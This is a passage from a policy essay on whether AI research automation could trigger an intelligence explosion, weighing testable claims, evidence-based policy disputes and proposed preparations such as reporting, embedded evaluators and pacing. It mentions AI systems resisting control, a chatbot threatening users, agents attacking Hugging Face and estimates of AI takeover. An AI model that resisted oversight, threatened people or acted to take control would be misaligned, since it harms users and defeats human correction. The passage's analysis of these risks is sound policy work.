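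The criticism that the premises are untestable applies less strongly to the reproduction number than to extinction. Economists have measured how research productivity changes in other industries, and each new AI model provides another observation of the feedback loop, much as small asteroid impacts provide evidence about large ones. But the physics of an impact is the same at every size, whereas the strength of the feedback may change as AI improves. The current estimate of roughly 0.6 is therefore a poor guide to the value after full automation.

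Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can check them. They suspect that forecasters who worry about AI tend to overestimate its dangers. However, the one relevant milestone forecast that anyone has checked was too low. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, while METR's central estimate implies about 1.7x. This is a single case, and it is not about extinction.

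Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. They concede that AI might speed up AI research without limit, but think automation is more likely to increase gradually than to reach a single moment when self-improvement begins. They also think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from how people use it, so a speed-up inside laboratories matters less.

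Gradual automation would not rule out an intelligence explosion, since Burtsev's loop passes its threshold smoothly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's impacts may be gradual at first even if it is not a normal technology. Slow adoption elsewhere also gives little protection against what happens inside an AI company, which can use its own systems immediately. For example, OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

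In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu respond to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They say a theory that makes no testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable", and that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly reinterpreted their views to fit new evidence. They don't demand evidence from superintelligence itself, which nobody has built.

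They compare the theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. They are criticizing a claim about AI systems' motives, which are hard to observe. The claim that AI progress will explode is more like a claim about what is in the biscuits, because parts of it can be tested in a laboratory.

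The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate any possible danger, even when the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein argues that this forbids every option. Strict drug approval protects patients from unsafe medicines but also delays useful ones, so the principle rules out both strict and lax approval. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

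Halting AI development could likewise delay medical research, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate economic power, and that a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone. In May 2026 they still argued, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, instead of imposing such restrictions.

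For potentially catastrophic dangers whose probabilities nobody can estimate, Sunstein proposed a narrower principle that gives special weight to the worst outcomes but still counts the cost of preventing them. It doesn't settle the AI case either, because people disagree about whether the worst outcome would come from continuing AI development or from stopping while others continue.

### What researchers can test now

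The case for early action combines several claims, and researchers don't have to test them all at once. For each testable claim, the table gives a result that would count against it.

| Claim | A result that would count against it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| AI help speeds up research | In a randomised trial with current models, whole research projects take as long with AI as without it | Companies; outside testers |
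| The gains pass into successor models | A company trains a model with and without the improvements AI contributed, and both perform equally well | Companies |
| The gains outpace rising difficulty | Research productivity falls over three model generations while AI's share of the work rises | Companies; embedded evaluators |
| The feedback strengthens as AI improves | Each point on a capability index adds no more to research productivity when AI leads 80 percent of the work than it did at 26 percent | Companies; embedded evaluators |
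| Development cycles shorten towards zero | The time from one model to a successor built with its help settles at several months | Companies; outsiders, roughly |

METR's 2025 trial tested the first claim, and the results went against it. Newer data favor the claim, but a good trial would time whole research projects, not just the coding.

A company could test the second claim by removing the AI-contributed changes from its training method and measuring how much performance it lost. Suppose a new method cuts the computing power needed for a given capability to a third, and removing AI's contributions would raise that requirement by 10 percent. AI would then account for about 9 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This would underestimate AI's contribution, because AI also helps people make their own discoveries faster. Companies could run the comparison on small models first,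 though some improvements matter only at full scale.

Whether gains compound depends on the third claim, which the productivity measure described earlier can test. Testing over three generations is better than testing over one because a single failed training run could temporarily lower productivity.

Late-warning arguments usually depend on the fourth claim too, since slow compounding just above the threshold would leave years to respond. Based on engineers' reports, the gain in research productivity is about 9 percent per index point, which is too little for feedback to sustain itself. If the figure were still 9 percent once AI led most of the work, a supporter could reply that the last few percent of automation matter most. That reply is reasonable, but it is also the kind of retreat Barnett and colleagues complain about, so supporters should say in advance what share of automation would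 settle the question.

The claim about development cycles matters only for the most extreme forecasts, in which capability approaches infinity in finite time. If cycles settled at four months because large training runs take that long, Ord's result on generation time would count strongly against those forecasts, but an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense would still be possible.

Researchers can also test the claim that governments respond too slowly. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, assumes that the institutions to govern transformative AI will take years to build. The legal histories described earlier support this, except where a regulator already has the power to act.

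### What nobody can test beforehand

Experiments on today's systems cannot show how large a jump would follow the threshold, because its size depends on how hard research becomes at capability levels no system has reached and on how strong feedback is once AI does most of the work. Data about today's models can rule out some of Burtsev's scenarios, but several scenarios with very different jumps could fit the same data.

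Narrower feedback loops give some idea of how fast AI might improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which became better than any person at chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to improve in a similar loop. Chess games are free to simulate, and mistakes in them harm nobody. Self-driving cars have to become safe enough to collect more data before each new round of learning. AI research falls in between, because a computer can run many small experiments quickly but the largest training runs take months and a great deal of money. This is a reason to expect progress slower than in chess and faster than in driving, which is still a very wide range.

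The point of no return is untestable for a different reason. Testers can check whether a company's monitoring catches misbehaviour by its current models, but not whether people could still stop a system that nobody has built. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others, giving developers time to find and fix problems. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

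The reassuring argument requires a long enough middle period. Its length depends on the size of the jump, the same untested quantity behind the alarming argument. In Burtsev's transient takeoff, AGI and superintelligence are 2.7 years apart, or about five half-year development cycles, which might be enough to find and fix serious problems. In his rapid transition, the gap is shorter than one cycle.

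### Is "there is no threshold" any better supported?

Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on their site, then called AI Snake Oil. If forecasts of extinction are unreliable, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger? That is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. Englander did not claim that restrictions were right, only that the uncertainty applies to both positions.

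If a quiet period would occur whether or not a threshold lies ahead, then it supports neither view, and treating it as evidence of safety is the same mistake as treating it as a warning. The two sides do disagree about what will happen as AI takes over more of the research. Those who doubt there is a threshold should expect research productivity to keep falling, as it has in other industries, while those who believe in one should expect it to start rising. The same measurements could test both predictions.

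Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the symmetry in a footnote, where they argue that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom, because a liberal state should not limit what people do on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This principle is about who must justify a policy and has no bearing on whether a threshold exists. Under it, a ban on training large models needs a great deal of justification, but a duty to report how research computing power is used needs less because it restricts companies much less.

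Sceptics can also point to many failed predictions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found the field of AI, hoped that ten people could make significant progress on machine intelligence in two months. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Good himself thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

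Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to use such a record. It estimates the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes as 1/(*n* + 2), so after ten failed predictions the next would have a chance of about 8 percent. That is far below the confidence of many enthusiasts, but not low enough to ignore when the possible loss is large. The rule also assumes that all the predictions are alike, but the earlier ones did not follow a measured speed-up in AI research. Even if the event eventually happens, a long run of failed predictions would come first. The record is therefore a good reason to discount confident dates but only weak evidence that the event will never happen.

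### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A parallel debate over how much proof governments need became prominent in 2024, after California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't understand the risks. The paper also called for research on marginal risk, the additional danger from AI compared with existing technology such as search engines. Five days later, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

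For an intelligence explosion, the natural equivalent of marginal risk is AI-attributable acceleration. METR estimated this in 2026, so the approach can be applied to the feedback loop, but it does not measure the size of the jump.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some dangers systematically. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some effects are hard to study in a laboratory. A good record can also mislead before an unprecedented failure, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

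They also argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three anonymous passages that urge caution before acting and invite readers to guess their subjects. One is a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from a 2024 letter against SB 1047. The passages are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show the third was wrong, because asking for more evidence is sensible when there is very little.

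The comparison with tobacco fits only part of the threshold argument. Tobacco companies had evidence of harm and played it down. AI companies likewise hold most of the data on whether AI speeds up their research and whether the gains reach the next model, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The lack of public evidence that critics point to on these questions may be partly due to the companies' secrecy. But the comparison doesn't extend to the size of the jump, which no company knows.

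Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, report incidents and document how they use computing power. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind of rule, but think it is a reason to hurry the second, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Such duties are still burdens, and information that companies report could later be used to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

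The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for transparency, early-warning systems and a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses. The AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out that this blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. Casper and colleagues complained that the milestones set by Bommasani's group were too vague to tell whether researchers had met them. They also objected that five of the seventeen signatories had not disclosed ties to companies, which is relevant when people with such ties ask lawmakers to wait.

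Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to advise the state. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. A threshold model is evidence by this definition, but a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. Burtsev's scenarios are therefore good evidence that late warning is possible, but not that it is likely. Measuring their inputs would make them better evidence of how likely it is.

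### What the acceleration of 2026 changed

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed mainly supports the claim that AI help speeds up research. It also somewhat supports the claim that gains reach successor models, because METR measured the speed-up in the models themselves. Tadepalli's argument about research chips reduces the share of the speed-up attributable to AI but doesn't eliminate it.

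There is still little evidence that the gains outpace rising difficulty, because a feedback loop that never compounds could have produced all of the acceleration. The size of the jump and the point of no return are as uncertain as before.

How much METR's finding should change anyone's mind depends on how often loops that stay below the threshold would produce the same acceleration. Suppose officials had thought there was a 20 percent chance that the loop would start to compound within a few years. Suppose also that a loop on its way there had a 50 percent chance of producing a speed-up like the one METR found. If a loop that would stay below the threshold had a 20 percent chance of producing one, the finding raises the probability to 38 percent. If that chance was 40 percent, the finding raises the probability only to 24 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large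 speed-up is weaker evidence of a coming explosion than it first appears.

The acceleration weakened one version of the objection, which relied on nothing unusual happening. But it also invites a new version, that if supporters expected both calm and acceleration, neither result tested their view. The best answer comes from forecasts recorded beforehand. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to a speed-up like the one METR measured, so the result counted against his forecast, because progress was faster than he expected. His theory was therefore testable, though not yet precise enough to trust.

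### The version of the argument that survives

Officials can act on a theory that has been only partly tested, as they did to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans would reach the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Before anyone had observed serious damage, other scientists checked the chemistry in laboratories and looked for the gases in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which the original theory had not predicted, and governments agreed on much broader limits two years later.

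The early theory of ozone depletion identified the mechanism correctly but misjudged the size and location of the damage. The 1978 ban on CFC spray cans was still reasonable, because the testable parts of the theory had held up and substitutes were fairly easy to find. AI is a harder case, since nobody has an easy substitute for faster research, and rival developers gain more from continuing than spray can makers did.

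The case for governments to restrict AI now fails if it rests only on the claims that AI might be just below a threshold and that nobody could tell. Those claims include no date, level or measurement, and they would have supported the same restriction in 1990.

The version of the case for early action that survives this objection starts from measurements. AI has probably sped up research at one leading company by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The best public estimate of the feedback is below the threshold but appears to be rising, and a new law usually takes about two years. Officials can therefore justify requiring reports of the data in the table above and setting limits that lapse unless a regulator renews them. They should also say in advance which results would end those measures, such as research productivity that keeps falling while automation rises. In 2016 the same argument would have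 justified much less, because AI wrote almost none of the code used in AI research.

By the earlier reasoning about costs and losses, a low-cost measure can be worth taking even if nobody knows the size of the jump. The immediate worldwide halt that MIRI wants would cost far more, so the case for it depends heavily on the size of the jump and the point of no return. MIRI may be right about both, but it can't show this in advance, and people who are sure that a halt will never be needed can't show that they are right either.

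## Which preparations are worth making if the threshold may not exist?

If there is no threshold, governments will still have paid for every preparation they made against one. Cost is therefore the natural test of whether to adopt a measure, and a low-regret measure is one that costs little even if no threshold exists. Setup time and reversibility help officials decide when to adopt it. They can wait for evidence before starting a measure that takes a week to set up, but if it takes three years, they have to start before they know whether they will need it. They also need less evidence to adopt a measure they can undo, such as a rule that can be repealed.

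Several groups published packages of preparations in the second half of 2026. The packages differ mainly in whether they would only build the means to slow AI development or also use them.

### The case that the window closes

The most prominent package of preparations is in the full paper behind GovAI's summary. Alan Chan of GovAI and Sören Mindermann of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy wrote it with 20 others, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. So people at companies trying to automate AI research have asked governments for ways to constrain it. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), a news report from 28 September, takes its title from the paper's last sentence, which warns that this may happen once an explosion begins.

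The group argues that progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Defences would also fall behind, because many depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and inject the vaccine. As people do less of the research, they would also lose the expertise they need to spot problems.

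A calculation in the supplementary material suggests how short the window could be. It starts when AI does all AI research, and it uses an average of estimates from three fields, which puts the return to research, *r*, at about 1.4. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress is then ten times as fast after about 17 months. The same equations give 2x after nine and a half months, so officials who waited for 2x would have less than eight months before 10x, while even a fairly quick law takes about two years.

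The calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval for *r* includes values below one, which would mean that progress fades instead. The group also warns that the estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly. So the window may be short, but nobody knows how likely that is.

The group wants companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Most are measurements described earlier, but the list also covers how a company decides whether to use a new AI research system more widely internally.

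Governments could also require independent assessors to test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or to work inside the company permanently. The group would model this on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the federal office that supervises national banks. The group would apply the strictest duties only to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some set level.

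The group's proposals for limiting speed include allowing further development only if safety measures are adequate and capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period. The cap resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Officials could also arrange with data centre operators to pause specific AI research jobs without stopping other work, and require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. The group also suggests war games and emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI.

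These are options for policymakers, and the paper gives no costs for them. Contingency plans and reporting do well on all three tests. A speed limit would be costly as soon as it applied, but governments can pass a law allowing one without deciding whether to use it.

### Building the option to slow down

The same distinction explains why so many employees of competing companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve. The letter warns that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not that anyone slow down now.

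Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures on the frontier lab employees' open letter. According to an early tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signatures are evidence of concern among people who can see the internal data, but most employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed.

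Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter is too soft. He writes that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He also doubts that security measures could contain AI systems that had begun to improve themselves in earnest. If he is right, an option to slow down would help little unless somebody used it early.

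In August, the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, examined the letter's claims in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The institute found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, though not for how much this would speed up progress. It judged that the other two claims, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments. It still recommends preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

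Fist and colleagues define pacing more narrowly than most people do. Officials would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, officials would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research, defences, or wider use of existing AI. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

The report sets five criteria for measures to take now. The measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. They should not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power. The report then makes 23 recommendations in seven areas.

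| Area | Main recommendations | Use if no explosion comes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish automation data voluntarily; Congress requires reports on risk management and incidents, and protects whistleblowers | Better evidence about ordinary AI accidents |
| Government expertise | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government; clearer roles for agencies; more intelligence on foreign AI | Expert advice on cyber and biological dangers |
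| Risk strategy | CAISI writes guidelines with thresholds and if-then commitments | Practice in planning |
| Verification | A consortium with industry, shared test hardware, prizes, and a data centre whose use outsiders can check | Checking compliance with other AI rules |
| Resilience | Stronger cyber and biological defences | Protection against ordinary attacks and epidemics |
| US lead | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; protection for model weights; more electricity and data centres | Economic growth, minus lost chip sales |
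| Cooperation | Joint guidelines with China through the existing dialogue; work between national AI institutes | A channel for handling other incidents |

Some of these costs are small. Funding CAISI at $84 million a year for ten years would cost $840 million. If its work reduced the damage from one $100 billion AI accident by a tenth, the money would be well spent as long as the chance of such an accident in those ten years was above 8.4 percent. The accident could be an ordinary cyberattack, so this calculation doesn't depend on a threshold existing. But the one-tenth reduction is an invented figure, and to reduce the damage, CAISI's expertise would have to change what companies or officials did.

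The measures to extend the US lead fit the criteria least well. Export controls reduce sales whether or not an explosion comes. New power plants and data centres would also give AI companies more computing power for research, and a shortage of chips could keep the feedback loop below its threshold. The argument for these measures is that a country can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts.

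The Institute for Progress and GovAI disagree about whether reporting indicators should be compulsory. The institute opposes legal mandates for data on the science of AI or on automation inside companies. It would rely on employees and industry bodies to revive publishing, and reserve legal duties for risk management. But as described earlier, the companies accelerating fastest have the most reason not to publish voluntarily. Confidential reports to the government might be a compromise, since the institute accepts that some sensitive information may be suitable only for the government.

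The defence research organisation RAND supports a similar approach on national security grounds. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy is to spend money now to keep options open, because nobody knows how the transition will unfold (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). *Radical Optionality* likewise favours regulatory capacity that creates no significant barrier to innovation. But it argues that, given the scale of the possible change, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. That claim weakens the case for low-regret measures, because it would justify expensive ones just as easily.

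### Why not leave the work to later AI?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in their 2025 paper that people can't always delegate the problems of an intelligence explosion to future AI. They are replying to the argument that governments might do better to wait, since an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems better than people at designing policy. They also argue that the outcome doesn't depend only on whether AI systems share human goals, because even if they did, people would still face many hard decisions in a few years that might contain a century of technological progress.

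The case for preparing early is strongest where decisions must be made before AI can help with them. An AI adviser can't settle in advance who will control the first systems capable of giving such advice. It can't quickly supply a vaccine factory, or hardware that lets two governments check each other's data centres. It also can't make either government trust advice from the other's AI.

Detailed rules for problems that arise late, such as the use of resources in space, can wait, because people might well write better ones with AI help. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore supports early work on physical infrastructure, limits on power, and institutions that rivals will trust, but gives much weaker support for early work on every problem an explosion could cause.

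### Slowing down now

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, not just have the option to, so that safety work has time to keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months.

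Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company accepts permanent embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He adds that some agreements between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, since competitors who jointly limit their output may break competition law.

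In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi describes them as a minimum of five elements and says that he opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

Amodei's supporters meant different things by pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not affect the feedback loop, which runs through internal use, and would widen the gap between what a company can do and what everyone else can do.

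Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks companies should probably slow down now, until the world has the security and governance to slow down later, when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His disagreement with the Institute for Progress is mostly about timing. If the necessary tools take 24 months to build and AI is 12 months from a dangerous level at its current speed, the tools will be ready in time only if companies develop AI at half that speed or slower. If the dangerous level is five years away, slowing down now achieves much less.

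Some of the tools may also not take that long. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace development with little setup time, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The Institute for Progress agrees that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules at home. But governments lack a reliable way to check compliance in other countries, so research on verification should start early, even though governments may never sign an agreement that uses it.

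### What slowing down would cost

Amodei himself gives the best reason not to slow down. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would save 5 million lives a year once it arrived, a one-year delay would mean 5 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

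Supporters of pacing can fairly call that a low bar, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, nobody can tell a reduction in extinction risk of that size from zero. The comparison therefore convinces only people who already trust estimates of extinction risk. Moving computing power from AI research into medical uses of existing AI, as the Institute for Progress suggests, would reduce the harm from delay but would not settle the disagreement.

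The main political objection to a slowdown is competition with China. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter by the commentator Alberto. If the United States slowed down alone, its lead would shrink. A May 2026 estimate cited by GovAI puts open models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders halved their speed and the followers kept theirs, the followers would catch up in eight months. But a leader moving at twice its old speed could return to the old speed without losing ground to followers who had never accelerated. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt and weaker against limits on an acceleration that only the leaders have achieved.

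Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to stop it from copying American models. This makes his third step harder, because that step asks China to cooperate with countries that are trying to keep it behind. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with Amodei's call. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips used in AI research. It has also led a letter supporting open models. Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so limits on a few large companies would matter less as open models improved.

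Whoever can slow AI development could also abuse that power. GovAI gives the example of a government that slows research at every company except a favoured one. Something close to this power already exists. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules or transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The administration opposed a slowdown but had already held back individual products. A law that set out when officials could intervene and required them to publish their reasons might limit this power more than it extended it.

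Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. If every company may improve by the same amount each quarter, nobody can overtake the leader. A limit that applies only above a certain level of capability lets smaller companies catch up, but also foreign and careless developers. No limit fully addresses both Karpf's objection and Trump's.

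### Ranking the measures

The table starts with the measures that need the least evidence. The ranking gives the most weight to cost and uses the other two tests to order measures with similar costs. Few of these measures have published cost estimates, so most entries are rough judgements.

| Rank | Measure | Cost if no explosion comes | Time to build | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
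| 1 | Emergency plans and war games | Very low | Months | Yes |
| 2 | Confidential reports on research automation and incidents | Low, since companies hold most of the data | About two years for a new law | Yes |
| 3 | Government expertise, such as CAISI | Low, with other uses | One to two years to hire staff | Yes |
| 4 | Embedded evaluators | Low to moderate | Months if companies agree | Yes |
| 5 | Research on verification | Moderate | Years | Yes, though not the spending |
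| 6 | Security for model weights | Moderate, but prevents ordinary theft | A year or more | Yes, but nobody can undo a theft |
| 7 | Cyber and biological defences | Moderate to high, with large other benefits | Years | Mostly |
| 8 | A legal power to cap research computing temporarily | Low until officials use it, apart from the risk of abuse | About two years for a law, then weeks | Yes, if each cap lapses automatically |
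| 9 | Tighter chip export controls | Moderate to high | Months | Partly, since rivals may build their own chips |
| 10 | A slowdown of all leading developers now | High | Weeks in one country, longer between countries | Yes, but not the lost time |
| 11 | An international halt with no end date | Very high | Probably years | Only by agreement |

A high rank doesn't mean a measure should start first. Verification research ranks fifth, but it takes years, so it can't wait for a warning. Officials could leave a slowdown in one country until later because they can impose it quickly if they already have the legal power.

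Supporters and sceptics of threshold models agree on much of the first seven rows. The researchers on both sides of the dispute over evidence-based policy wanted more transparency, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences that help society recover from shocks. Even Trump, who refuses to slow AI development, signed the voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors.

People disagree sharply over the legal power to impose a cap. Supporters want officials to have it before the evidence is clear, while sceptics fear that officials will use it on weak evidence or for political ends. Both sides have reason to prefer narrow rules written in calm conditions to rules a government improvises after a disaster. The administration's handling of new models in the summer of 2026, before any such rules existed, suggests that improvised rules would give officials more discretion.
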